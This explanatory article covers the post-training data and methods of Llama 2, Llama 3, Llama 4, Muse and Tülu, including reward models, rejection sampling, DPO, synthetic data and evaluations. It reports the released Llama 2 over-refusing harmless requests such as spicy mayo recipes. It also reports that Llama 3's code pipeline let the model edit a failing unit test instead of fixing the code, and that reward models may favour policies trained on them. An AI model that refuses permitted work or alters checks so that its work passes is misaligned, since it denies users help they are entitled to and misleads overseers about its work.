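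Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version just before it. V3, which learned from V2's samples alone, was better overall but worse than earlier versions at composing lines that rhyme, which Meta noticed by reading the outputs. From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data, and Touvron and colleagues write that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. It is plausible that the older samples helped, because a skill that is rare in one round's best samples gets little training in the next, and adding older samples restores examples of it. This also fits the theoretical result above that mixing in earlier data limits drift. But the paper gives no figures for either the loss or the improvement, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much the older samples contributed.

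PPO needed a single reward, so Meta combined the two scores with a rule. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt was tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.8 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.8 if its safety score is 0.4, but 0.1 if its safety score is 0.1, however helpful it is. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it, so the tags on risky prompts mattered. Meta then rescaled the rewards to balance them against the KL penalty and trained for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so training took between 18 and 37 hours.

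### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT

Meta tracked progress by comparing each version with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, using its own reward models as judges. After V3, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. Meta had not yet used PPO, so it reached this point with only SFT and rejection sampling.

Ahead of AI's *LLM Training*, another newsletter article, notes that V5 did better with PPO than without it in the same chart. This is the only direct evidence of what PPO added, and it is limited. The PPO version had more training as well as a different kind, and another round of rejection sampling might also have helped. No version was trained with PPO alone. The reward models' scores are also unreliable for this comparison, because PPO trains the policy to raise them.

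Touvron and colleagues knew that their reward models might be biased towards their own chat model. They also measured its progress with a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that the chat model was exploiting Meta's reward models. This check wasn't fully independent, because Meta's reward models had also been trained on public preference data. They then used GPT-4 as a judge, randomly swapping the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat's win rate was lower with GPT-4 than with the reward models, but still above 60% for the latest version.

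Human annotators rated Llama 2 less favorably than GPT-4 did. Meta had three annotators compare each pair of answers to about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. Against ChatGPT, the 70B model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a win rate of about 53% excluding ties. These prompts differed from the ones GPT-4 judged, so the difference in judges can't explain the whole gap. But the order of the results is what one would expect if reward models favor a policy trained on their scores more than other judges do.

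The human result is also less reliable than it looks. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the helpfulness comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was near the bottom of that range for the comparison with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had received the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, which told it to be helpful, safe and honest. When Meta removed it, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. The test prompts included no coding. On some factual questions that both models answered correctly, annotators chose Llama 2-Chat for its style.

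Meta also used human evaluations to validate major versions during development, but it published human win rates only for the finished models. The published evidence for gains from one version to the next therefore comes from the reward models and GPT-4. With 584 helpfulness prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so small gains between versions could be noise.

### What Meta changed one at a time

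New versions came with more comparisons, a newer reward model, more prompts and samples from a better policy, so the progress from V1 to V5 can't be credited to any one of these changes. Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of only two parts of the reward models, the margin and the extra safety loss, by reporting results with and without each. For the chat model itself, they varied two sources of data.

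In the first experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six models with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. More safety data raised the average safety score substantially, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. That average didn't reflect an increase in refusals of harmless requests, which affected a narrow range of prompts. With all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one about a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Users soon met such refusals in the released model. Interconnects described it declining to explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process on a computer.

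The second experiment used synthetic data, which needed no new human labels. Early versions of the model tended to forget standing instructions, such as to play a public figure, after a few turns. Meta attached an instruction of this kind to every user message in a set of dialogues and sampled answers from the latest model. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and trained on the result. Because the answers still followed the instruction, the model learned to keep following the first message. Without this data, the model could still refer back to its instructions at the second turn, but did so only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. With it, the model succeeded every time up to the twentieth turn. Meta tested only hobbies and public figures, two of the kinds of instruction it had trained on, so the test conditions were close to the best possible.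 Even so, this is one of the largest effects measured in the project.

Touvron and colleagues ran no such test on the main purchase, the 1.4 million comparisons. They didn't train a chat model using a reward model built only on the public datasets, or on a tenth of Meta's comparisons. They also didn't compare rejection sampling with PPO at the same amount of compute, or train on GPT-4's choices instead of the annotators'.

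## How did Llama 3 mix human labels with synthetic data?

For Llama 3, Meta kept paying annotators to compare answers but used models to write most of the answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which the team post-trained in six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. The team also tried PPO but chose DPO, which it found needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on IFEval. It published no scores from the comparison.

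### One of the six rounds

Each round began with annotators talking to Llama models. At every turn, two different models answered, and the annotator chose one answer and rated how strongly they preferred it, on almost the same four-level scale as for Llama 2. The two models could differ in training data and recipe, so one might be stronger at code and the other at ordinary conversation.

In a new editing step, annotators could improve the answer they had chosen, either by hand or by giving the model feedback to revise it. Part of the data therefore ranks three responses, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. For the sky prompt, an annotator might prefer the answer with three clear paragraphs and then fix a sentence in it that confuses scattering with reflection. The ranking implies three preference pairs. The pair with the edited answer and its original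 is probably the most precise, because the two texts differ only in the fixed sentence, so the reward model can't learn the preference from length or layout.

The team then trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, starting from the pre-trained model. They put each prompt and its two or three responses into one training row, with the responses in random order. This made training more efficient and did not reduce accuracy in their ablations. They also removed the margin that Llama 2's loss used for strong preferences, because it helped less as the data grew.

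The team then used rejection sampling. For each prompt the annotators had written, the team generated between 10 and 30 responses and used the reward model to select one. The responses usually came from the best chat model so far, but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill. In later rounds, the team added system prompts, which are standing instructions, to steer the responses towards a suitable tone, style or format. This could provide more well-formatted answers to choose from.

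Meta combined the selected responses with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data to form the SFT set. SFT restarted from the pre-trained model and took 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models. Meta then ran DPO on the newest comparisons and used the resulting models to generate answers for the next round of annotation.

At each stage, the team also trained several versions of the model with different data or settings and averaged their parameters. No single data mixture produced the final model, which makes it hard to trace back to its data.

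### Old comparisons for the reward model, new ones for DPO

The reward model and DPO use the same kind of data for different purposes. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, on any topic, so it benefits from a large and varied dataset. It can also learn from older comparisons, because an annotator's judgement that one explanation is clearer than another still holds when the models that wrote them are out of date.

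The Llama team says it used mostly recent batches for DPO because they are closer to what the current policy produces. DPO changes the probability of the responses in its pairs, so it gains little from old mistakes that the current model no longer makes. It would still train on those pairs if they were included, because every pair has the same loss at the first step, even if the policy would never write either response. The team gives no score for DPO on the whole collection, so the size of the benefit of using recent batches is unknown.

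For both purposes, the team kept only pairs that the annotator had marked "significantly better" or "better", the top two levels. Llama 2's results suggest that labels on closer pairs are less reliable. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on about 81% of the clearest pairs and 55% of the closest. If those were also the shares of correct labels, 100 clear pairs would have 81 right labels and 19 wrong ones, while 100 close pairs would have 55 right and 45 wrong. Without a margin, the loss treats clear and close pairs alike.

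Meta doesn't report the downsides of dropping near-ties. Annotators had found more and more near-ties as Llama 2 improved, so dropping them could waste a growing part of the labelling budget. Meta targeted the model's weaknesses with harder prompts after each round, which may have limited the number of near-ties. Dropping near-ties may also hurt rejection sampling. The reward model has to choose among up to 30 answers from one policy, many of them close in quality, and pairs with clear differences do little to train it for that.

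Two changes to DPO dealt with side effects of the loss. Every response contains formatting tokens, such as the one that marks its end. When these appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, DPO tries to make the same token more and less likely at once. The team saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or break off abruptly, and excluded these tokens from the loss. The other change was the SFT-like term on the chosen response:

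$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_c)$$

They set DPO's own $\beta$ to 0.1.

### What went into the two mixtures

Meta published the shares of each domain in the comparisons and in the general SFT set, which leaves out safety data:

| Domain | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
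| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | 8.1% |
| Long context | not listed | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools make up 13% of the comparisons but 36% of the SFT examples. These are largely domains where a model can write the data and a program can check some of it, while general English depends more on someone's opinion of the answer. Meta gave an exact count of Llama 2's comparisons, but it didn't report how many it bought for Llama 3 or how many SFT examples it used. It also didn't report how many of the SFT examples came from people, rejection sampling or synthetic pipelines.

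The exception is multilingual data, of which 44.2% came from existing language-processing tasks rewritten as dialogues, 34.6% was translated reasoning data, 18.8% was rejection-sampled and 2.4% came from human annotators. If these shares apply to the mixture in the table, human-written multilingual examples were about 0.07% of it. People contributed more than this figure suggests, because the rejection-sampled responses answer prompts that people wrote, and the reward model that selected them was trained on people's choices.

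Linguists and native speakers supplied the human examples, mostly open-ended requests. In early rounds of rejection sampling, the team picked the temperature at random between 0.2 and 1, but high values made the model switch languages mid-answer, so they used 0.6 for the final round. Before selecting answers with the reward model, they removed any in the wrong language or script, such as a reply in Devanagari to someone writing Hindi in Latin letters. They generally avoided machine translation because it can sound unnatural and carries over the assumptions of English-speaking culture. They did translate mathematical problems, whose wording is simple, and report strong gains on a multilingual mathematics test, though they don't give figures.

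Llama 3 used synthetic data for long documents because SFT on short examples alone had badly damaged the model's ability to handle long texts, and annotators can hardly read a hundred pages for every label. Earlier Llama 3 models wrote questions about sections of long documents, and summaries of summaries. After "careful ablations", the team chose to make 0.1% of the SFT examples long-document ones. Because these average about 38,000 tokens each, they account for roughly 5% of all tokens in the SFT set, but they contain only 0.3% of the response tokens, which are the only ones SFT uses to compute its loss.

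For tool use, such as running a search or a Python program, Meta relied more on people. Annotators compared individual messages within a task, because a good final answer can follow a bad search query. If both messages had major problems, they edited one and continued the conversation from the edited version. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use, so that annotators had less to correct. It discarded about 30% of the single-step examples because of calls that wouldn't run or other formatting errors. Meta didn't use rejection sampling for tool use because it had seen no gains on its tool benchmarks.

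Safety data also came mainly from people. Meta found these human annotations prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where a policy was subtle, so it gave annotators AI-assisted tools for quality control. It also used models to generate more adversarial prompts. To limit needless refusals, Meta added harmless prompts that look dangerous, which Llama 2 had often refused. Meta reports that in extensive ablations, data quality mattered more than quantity, but it publishes no comparison of the two.

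### Two quality filters that disagree

Since models had written most of the data, Meta cleaned it in several steps. It first used simple rules to deal with habits such as overusing emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. It then gave each example two separate scores. The first came from the reward model, and an example passed if its score was in the top quarter. The second came from a Llama 3 model, which rated general English on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction-following and tone, and code on a two-point scale for bugs and for meeting the user's intention. An example needed full marks to pass this second check.

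The reward model and the judge often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that either one rated highly. Suppose the judge gives full marks to 30% of the examples, independently of whether the reward model ranks them in its top quarter. Then 7.5% of the examples would pass both filters and 47.5% would pass at least one. Keeping every example that passes at least one filter preserves much more data, including good answers that the other filter rejected, but it also keeps bad answers that only one filter rejected.

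Meta's evidence for keeping every example that either filter accepts is that this combination had the best recall on an internal test set. Recall is the share of good examples that a filter keeps. Combining two filters this way can't give lower recall than either one alone, so the result is weak evidence for the rule. The share of bad examples among those kept would be more informative, but Meta doesn't report it.

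The way reward models learn may explain the disagreement. Their loss compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine whether a good poem should score above a good proof. Selecting the top quarter of scores across prompts may therefore favour kinds of prompt that tend to score high. The judge applies the same written criteria to every example, but it may share the blind spots of the Llama models that wrote the text.

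The last step removed near-duplicates. The team grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality times difficulty. They measured difficulty by another Llama rating and the number of separate intentions in the prompt. Going down each ranking, they kept a conversation only if it was different enough from those already kept. A harder example could therefore be kept over an easier one on the same subject, even if the easier one had a slightly better answer.

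Difficulty mattered because filtering only for quality can remove too many hard prompts, as Meta found with code. Rejection-sampled answers about programming often mix prose with code fragments that can't run, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score them instead of testing them by execution. Each answer could earn one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those that earned both. Benchmark scores fell because this removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, for which perfect answers are rare. For example, if 80% of answers to easy prompts and 20% of answers to hard ones pass, a set that was half hard becomes only one-fifth hard.

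The team then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they satisfied the judge, and reported "optimal downstream performance". They gave no figures for the drop or the recovery. The account is still useful because developers have less reason to embellish a decision that went wrong. It also shows that better responses don't make up for a poorer set of prompts.

### Learning from a larger model, and from itself

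*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. In early experiments, however, training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta developed part of the synthetic code data in response to this problem.

The mathematics of SFT makes the second result unsurprising. Suppose a model $\pi_\theta$ trains on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, with no selection. The average direction in which they push its parameters $\theta$ is

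$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

When a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the effects of different samples cancel on average, so there is nothing to learn. But any particular dataset is finite, so its accidents and mistakes don't cancel exactly, and repeated training can reinforce them. A larger model's answers differ systematically from a smaller model's, so imitating them moves the smaller model towards one that is better at programming.

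Selection changes the picture. If only responses that pass a check go into the dataset, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's chance of passing, the average push becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

which is the direction that raises the chance of passing. The new information comes from the check, not from the model's text. Meta's procedure only approximates this, since each round of SFT restarted from the pre-trained model and special prompts shaped the samples, but it followed the same idea by adding feedback from running the code.

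Llama 3's pipeline for synthetic coding data produced about a million dialogues. The team showed the model random snippets of existing code and asked for programming problems inspired by them, which gave a wider range of topics than asking for problems outright. The model then solved each problem in a given language, with comments explaining its reasoning. A parser and a style checker checked for errors such as undefined variables. The model also wrote unit tests, and the team ran the solution against them in an isolated environment. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check reached the SFT set.

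About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. This shows that the model could use an error message within a conversation, which Meta interprets as learning from the feedback. It doesn't show whether training on such conversations improved the model, and Meta gives no figure for that.

The unit tests are also weaker than tests written by someone else. Suppose the model writes a median function that doesn't handle lists with no single middle number, such as a list of four. If its tests contain the same mistake, the wrong function passes. Meta's pipeline allowed the model to respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the code. The team acknowledges that it could only approximate correctness.

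Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples in total. Besides the million with execution feedback, about 1.2 million came from a method Meta calls backtranslation, used for tasks like explaining or documenting code, where running a program reveals little about quality. Llama 3 wrote an explanation of real code, then tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone. It compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the highest-rated examples. This test should filter out explanations that omit an important step, but it may give high ratings to ones that merely restate the code line by line.

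That leaves roughly half a million examples for the third method, which translated programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP. The team caught many faulty translations by compiling and running them. They report significant improvement in the less common languages, but again don't give figures from before and after. They also don't say how many of the 2.7 million examples were in the final SFT set. If all of them were, the whole set would have at least 18 million examples, since the table lists code as 14.9% of it.

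### Checking the steps of a solution

Meta lacked good prompts as well as good answers for mathematics. It turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers, listed mathematical skills, and asked people to write prompts for the skills where the model did badly. Llama 3 then generated a varying number of step-by-step solutions to each prompt, and Meta kept those with the correct final answer.

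A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but a model that learns this method will fail on 26/63. Meta used several further filters against such solutions. It used Llama 3 itself to check whether solutions were valid. It also used reward models trained for mathematics to score the outcome and the individual steps, and removed solutions with faulty steps.

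For harder problems, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution step by step. It tries several possible next steps, scores them with a reward model, and spends more of its samples on the promising ones. Choosing the best of 30 complete solutions requires finishing every attempt, but the search can abandon one when it recognises an early mistake. This matters for long solutions because if a model gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, less than 3% of its complete attempts succeed. The benefit depends on how well the reward model judges unfinished work.

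Some solutions mixed text with Python, and the team ran the code to find invalid ones. They also had the model correct its own incorrect attempts, so part of the data shows how to recover from an error. They report no results for any single filter, so the published evidence doesn't show whether the elaborate checks improved on matching the final answer alone.

Meta used a similar procedure to teach Llama 3 to decline factual questions it tended to get wrong. Meta took a passage from the pre-training data, had the model write a question about it, and sampled several answers without showing the passage. The model then checked the answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal for the training set. The purpose was to teach the model the limits of its existing knowledge rather than new facts.

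### Figures for the finished model

Most numbers in the Llama 3 paper either describe the data or score the finished models. The scores do show how much post-training achieved as a whole. The table gives them for the base model and then the finished assistant, adding HumanEval, a test of short Python functions scored with unit tests:

| Base model → finished assistant | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
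| HumanEval | 37.2 → 72.6 | 58.5 → 80.5 | 61.0 → 89.0 |
| MATH | 20.3 → 51.9 | 41.4 → 68.0 | 53.8 → 73.8 |
| GSM8K | 57.2 → 84.5 | 83.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 96.8 |

These scores come from separate evaluations, which may have prompted the models differently, and HumanEval is so small that the base scores have a margin of error of more than seven points. The gains are still large. On MATH, they shrink with model size, from 32 points for the 8B model to 20 for the 405B model. This could be because small models learn from a larger model's solutions, or because they have more room to improve. On HumanEval, however, the 405B model gained more than the 70B model.

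Meta's best evidence about data proportions comes from safety training, and suggests that the right mixture depends on model size. Meta compared how often the 8B and 70B models broke the safety policy and how often they refused harmless prompts when trained on different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. The 8B model needed a higher share of safety data to be as safe as the 70B model, and it was harder to make it that safe without making it refuse too many harmless prompts.

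The human evaluation compared only finished models. On about 7,000 prompts that the modelling teams hadn't seen, the 405B model was roughly level with GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta noticed that tone, structure and length strongly influenced the annotators, and says it was optimising for these qualities in post-training. Part of the gain from the preference comparisons, 82% of which were general-English, may therefore have been a style that annotators like.

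### Llama 4 and what came after

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), a blog post, describes a different order of stages, with light SFT followed by online reinforcement learning (RL) and then light DPO. Meta had found that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much before online RL, and saw the harm mostly in reasoning, code and mathematics. Online RL is on-policy, like PPO, so it can only reward responses that the model produces. If earlier training has made those responses too uniform, better approaches may never appear.

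Meta again used Llama models as judges, this time to find easy examples. It removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy and trained on the rest. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training, it removed 95%. The code judge for Llama 3 had accidentally done the opposite, removing hard prompts while filtering for good answers.

Difficulty also governed the RL stage. Meta alternated between training the policy and using it to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth it dropped prompts with "zero advantage", meaning that no response scored better or worse than expected. With a pass-or-fail reward and $K$ responses compared against each other, this happens when all pass or all fail, which has a probability of

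$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

Suppose the policy generates eight responses to each problem. The chance that all eight are correct is 43% if it solves the problem nine times in ten, but under 1% if it solves it half the time. Easy prompts and impossible ones both waste much of the computing.

Meta used DPO last, in a smaller role, to correct remaining problems with response quality. It credits the choice of harder prompts with a "step change in performance" but doesn't report scores with and without it, or scores for the same model trained with the old order of stages. The post also omits the data mixture and the number of human comparisons. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent summary of public information, despite being titled like a technical report, and states that Meta didn't publish it.

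Meta doesn't appear to have released an account as detailed as the Llama 3 paper since. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions additional safety post-training without describing its data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a model distilled from the much larger Muse Spark, comes closest. The model's SFT data was both synthetic and human-generated, but the report's description of this stage doesn't give the proportions. Meta also collected responses that Muse Spark had generated during its own RL training and kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, giving priority to later checkpoints. This is a form of rejection sampling in which the smaller model is trained on the larger one's responses, as the small Llama 2 models were.

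After SFT, Muse Glimmer generated responses, and Muse Spark's predictions showed which continuations were likely at each token. This gave the small model far more detailed feedback on its own mistakes than one score per response would. It was then trained with RL, using rewards from reward models, verifiers and completed tasks. Meta reports in *Muse Glimmer 30B* that RL was consistently more successful after the token-by-token stage than directly after SFT, but gives no scores for the two routes.

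## How was Tülu's data built, and how much did each part add?

The first Tülu used only SFT. Tülu 2 added DPO on preferences judged by GPT-4, and Tülu 3 added RLVR and much more data made for particular skills.

### Human and GPT-written answers in the first Tülu

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA models separately on each of twelve public datasets and on two mixtures. The first mixture had about 250,000 examples from four datasets they class as human-written: FLAN v2 (a large collection of older language-processing tasks), a set of worked reasoning problems, and Dolly and Open Assistant, which both contain instructions with answers. The second mixture added about 240,000 examples with answers from language models, mostly OpenAI's. The largest part of these came from ShareGPT, which contains chatbot conversations that users had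 shared online.

At 13 billion parameters, the model trained on the human mixture averaged 39.2 over six tests, and the one trained on the combined mixture averaged 45.2. AlpacaEval accounted for 60% of the gain. The first version of AlpacaEval was used, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, with no correction for length. Another 30% of the gain came from programming, for which the human mixture had no dedicated dataset.

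These scores don't show that GPT's answers were better than people's. The combined mixture was also twice as large, covered more skills and had longer answers. Answers averaged 358 tokens in ShareGPT and 31 in FLAN v2. Across models trained on different datasets, the AlpacaEval win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens per answer. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote answers of about 213 tokens, and the model trained on them won 58% of its comparisons. The model trained on Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model and averaged 65 tokens, won 22%.

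No dataset was best at everything. Training on the worked reasoning problems raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, but the resulting model won only 6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Training on ShareGPT gave the highest win rate, 70.5%, but a lower GSM8K score of 27.0. Ai2's later mixtures therefore combine datasets that target different skills.

### UltraFeedback and Tülu 2

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) switched to Llama 2 as the base model and cut the SFT mixture from 490,445 examples to 326,154. They took fewer examples from FLAN, dropped Dolly because it had done poorly in earlier tests, and added more GPT-written answers to complex prompts. On the same base model, the new mixture raised the average score from 47.8 to 54.2 for the 7B model, but only from 71.5 to 72.4 for the 70B model. About two-thirds of the 7B gain came from one test, where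 the share of toxic answers fell from 39.9% to 7.0%.

They then ran DPO on the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which was built to replace human preference labels with GPT-4's. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family. A small and a large Llama 2 write in a similar style but differ in quality, so a model trained on the data is less likely to confuse style with quality. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, such as honesty, which made the responses more varied.

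GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instructions described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each rating. It saw all four responses to a prompt at once, which was meant to keep its standards consistent.

Cui and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one in which GPT-4 gave each response a single overall score. They trained a reward model on each kind of score, adding the same public preference data both times. On a set of human choices between answers researched on the web, the model trained on the detailed ratings matched the human choice 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores matched it 62.0% of the time. On three other human datasets, the two differed by a percentage point or less. GPT-4 also saw the responses one at a time when giving overall scores, so the difference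 may come from that rather than from rating four aspects separately.

DPO on this data had mixed effects on Tülu 2. TydiQA in the table tests question answering in 11 languages, and the average covers seven tests:

| Before DPO → after DPO | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

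The 70B model gained 8.5 points on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judged, but lost 17.8 on the multilingual test, so its average fell. Ivison and colleagues attribute that loss to the mostly English data used in both SFT and DPO. The AlpacaEval gain is hard to interpret because the model's answers became 40% longer and this version of the test didn't adjust for length. The researchers left TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, out of the comparison because UltraFeedback contained prompts from it.

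### Where Tülu 3's prompts and answers came from

Ai2 began work on Tülu 3 by training Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 2 mixture and looking for skills on which it lagged behind other models. For each of these skills, Lambert and colleagues built a specialised mixture and kept the version that scored best on it, regardless of its effect on the others. The best scores gave them a rough ceiling for each skill. They then merged the mixtures and added or removed datasets to bring the general model closer to those ceilings.

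The final SFT mixture had 939,344 prompts:

| Skill | Prompts | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | GPT-4o; two public collections |
| Code | 142,275 | 15.1% | A public collection; GPT-4o |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12.4% | Chatbot users, volunteers and paid workers |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% | Models, users and annotators |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2; questions on science and tables |
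| Other languages | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya, a public multilingual dataset |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | GPT-4o |

Ai2 replaced ShareGPT, the most useful single dataset for the first Tülu, with WildChat because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations. WildChat contains real users' prompts and GPT-4's answers.

GPT-4o wrote about 285,000 of the prompts, 30% of the total. Because a model that receives the same request thousands of times tends to produce the same few problems, Ai2 gave GPT-4o a different persona each time, drawn from a set of about 250,000, and asked for a problem that would suit that person. One persona was a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to the mathematical problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. For prompts with precise instructions, the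 team wrote 33 examples covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, and GPT-4o generated about 30,000 more.

Public datasets sometimes contain test questions, so the team searched for overlaps. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. As a result, they removed 11.3% of one mathematics collection. Average scores fell slightly after the removal, which would be expected if some of the earlier performance had come from memorization.

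People wrote few of the answers in the SFT mixture. Open Assistant and No Robots, a dataset written by paid experts, supplied 16,632 examples. Ai2's team also wrote responses to 24 prompts by hand and included each one ten times, which brings the total to 1.8% of the mixture. In Tülu 2, prompts of this kind asked the model about itself and its developers. FLAN v2 adds another 9.6% if answers from older datasets count as human, as Wang and colleagues counted them. Ai2 generally kept a public dataset's answers if they came from people or a strong model, and otherwise used GPT-4o to write new ones. People had more influence on the prompts, 100,000 of which came from WildChat alone.

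### How a prompt became a preference pair

Ai2 built Tülu 3's preference data using UltraFeedback's method with newer models. It took some prompts from the SFT mixture and added new ones. For each prompt, it sampled responses from four models, drawn from a pool of open and proprietary models of various sizes. GPT-4o rated the responses on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback. The choice of judge made little difference in Ai2's tests.

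Take the sky prompt again, with its three paragraphs for a ten-year-old. The ratings here are invented:

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three clear, correct paragraphs | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: five clear, correct paragraphs | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C: one correct but technical paragraph | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
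| D: three paragraphs on how the sky reflects the ocean | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |

Response A has the highest average, so it becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is picked from B, C and D with equal probability. The model mostly learns to count paragraphs if the rejected response is B, and mostly learns some physics if it is D.

Averaging can also produce a misleading pair. Without response A, B would be the chosen response, even though it breaks the one instruction that a program could check. Pairing B with D would teach the model to prefer five paragraphs to the three that the user asked for. This can happen because instruction-following counts for only a quarter of the average, while a factual mistake can lower both the honesty and truthfulness scores.

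This may be why the pairs built by relaxing a constraint, whose order doesn't depend on ratings, worked better for precise instructions. Adding them clearly raised the IFEval score, while adding about 26,000 rated pairs raised it by only one point, even though a program had checked the chosen responses against the constraints.

The final mixture for the 8B model had 271,409 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Share |
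|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, responses from other models | 96,911 | 35.7% |
| Tülu 2 prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | 24.1% |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 41,635 | 15.3% |
| Persona prompts, one constraint relaxed for the rejected response | 19,890 | 7.3% |
| SFT prompts, one response from Tülu's own SFT model | 19,444 | 7.2% |
| WildChat prompts also used in SFT | 17,207 | 6.3% |
| WildChat prompts that contain a constraint | 10,792 | 4.0% |

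Lambert and colleagues describe their preference data as on-policy in the overview of their recipe, but only 19,444 pairs, or 7%, come from the set built with on-policy responses. Only one response in each of those pairs comes from Tülu's SFT model, so on-policy responses from this set make up less than 4% of all responses in the mixture. The preference data also emphasizes constraints much more than the SFT data does. Prompts with precise instructions made up 3% of the SFT mixture, while the three sets built around constraints make up 35% of the preference pairs.

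GPT-4o judged the responses, so people contributed to the preference pairs mainly by writing prompts. WildChat's users did not know their prompts would be used this way.

For the 70B model, Ai2 left out the persona pairs and added 82,783 pairs with WildChat prompts that it hadn't used in SFT, for a total of 334,302 pairs. It had also tried persona pairs for mathematics and code, but these didn't improve the scores they were meant to. Compared with DPO on the original UltraFeedback, the final mixtures scored 1.8 points higher on average at 8B and 3.3 points higher at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the 70B model gained more because it was already stronger than most of the models that had written UltraFeedback's responses. The new mixtures differ from UltraFeedback in their prompts, responses, judge and size, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

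### What each stage added

Ai2 evaluated every stage on the same twelve tests. The table gives the averages for both model sizes and selected scores for the 8B model. The safety score is itself an average over six tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 8B | 60.1 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Average, 70B | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
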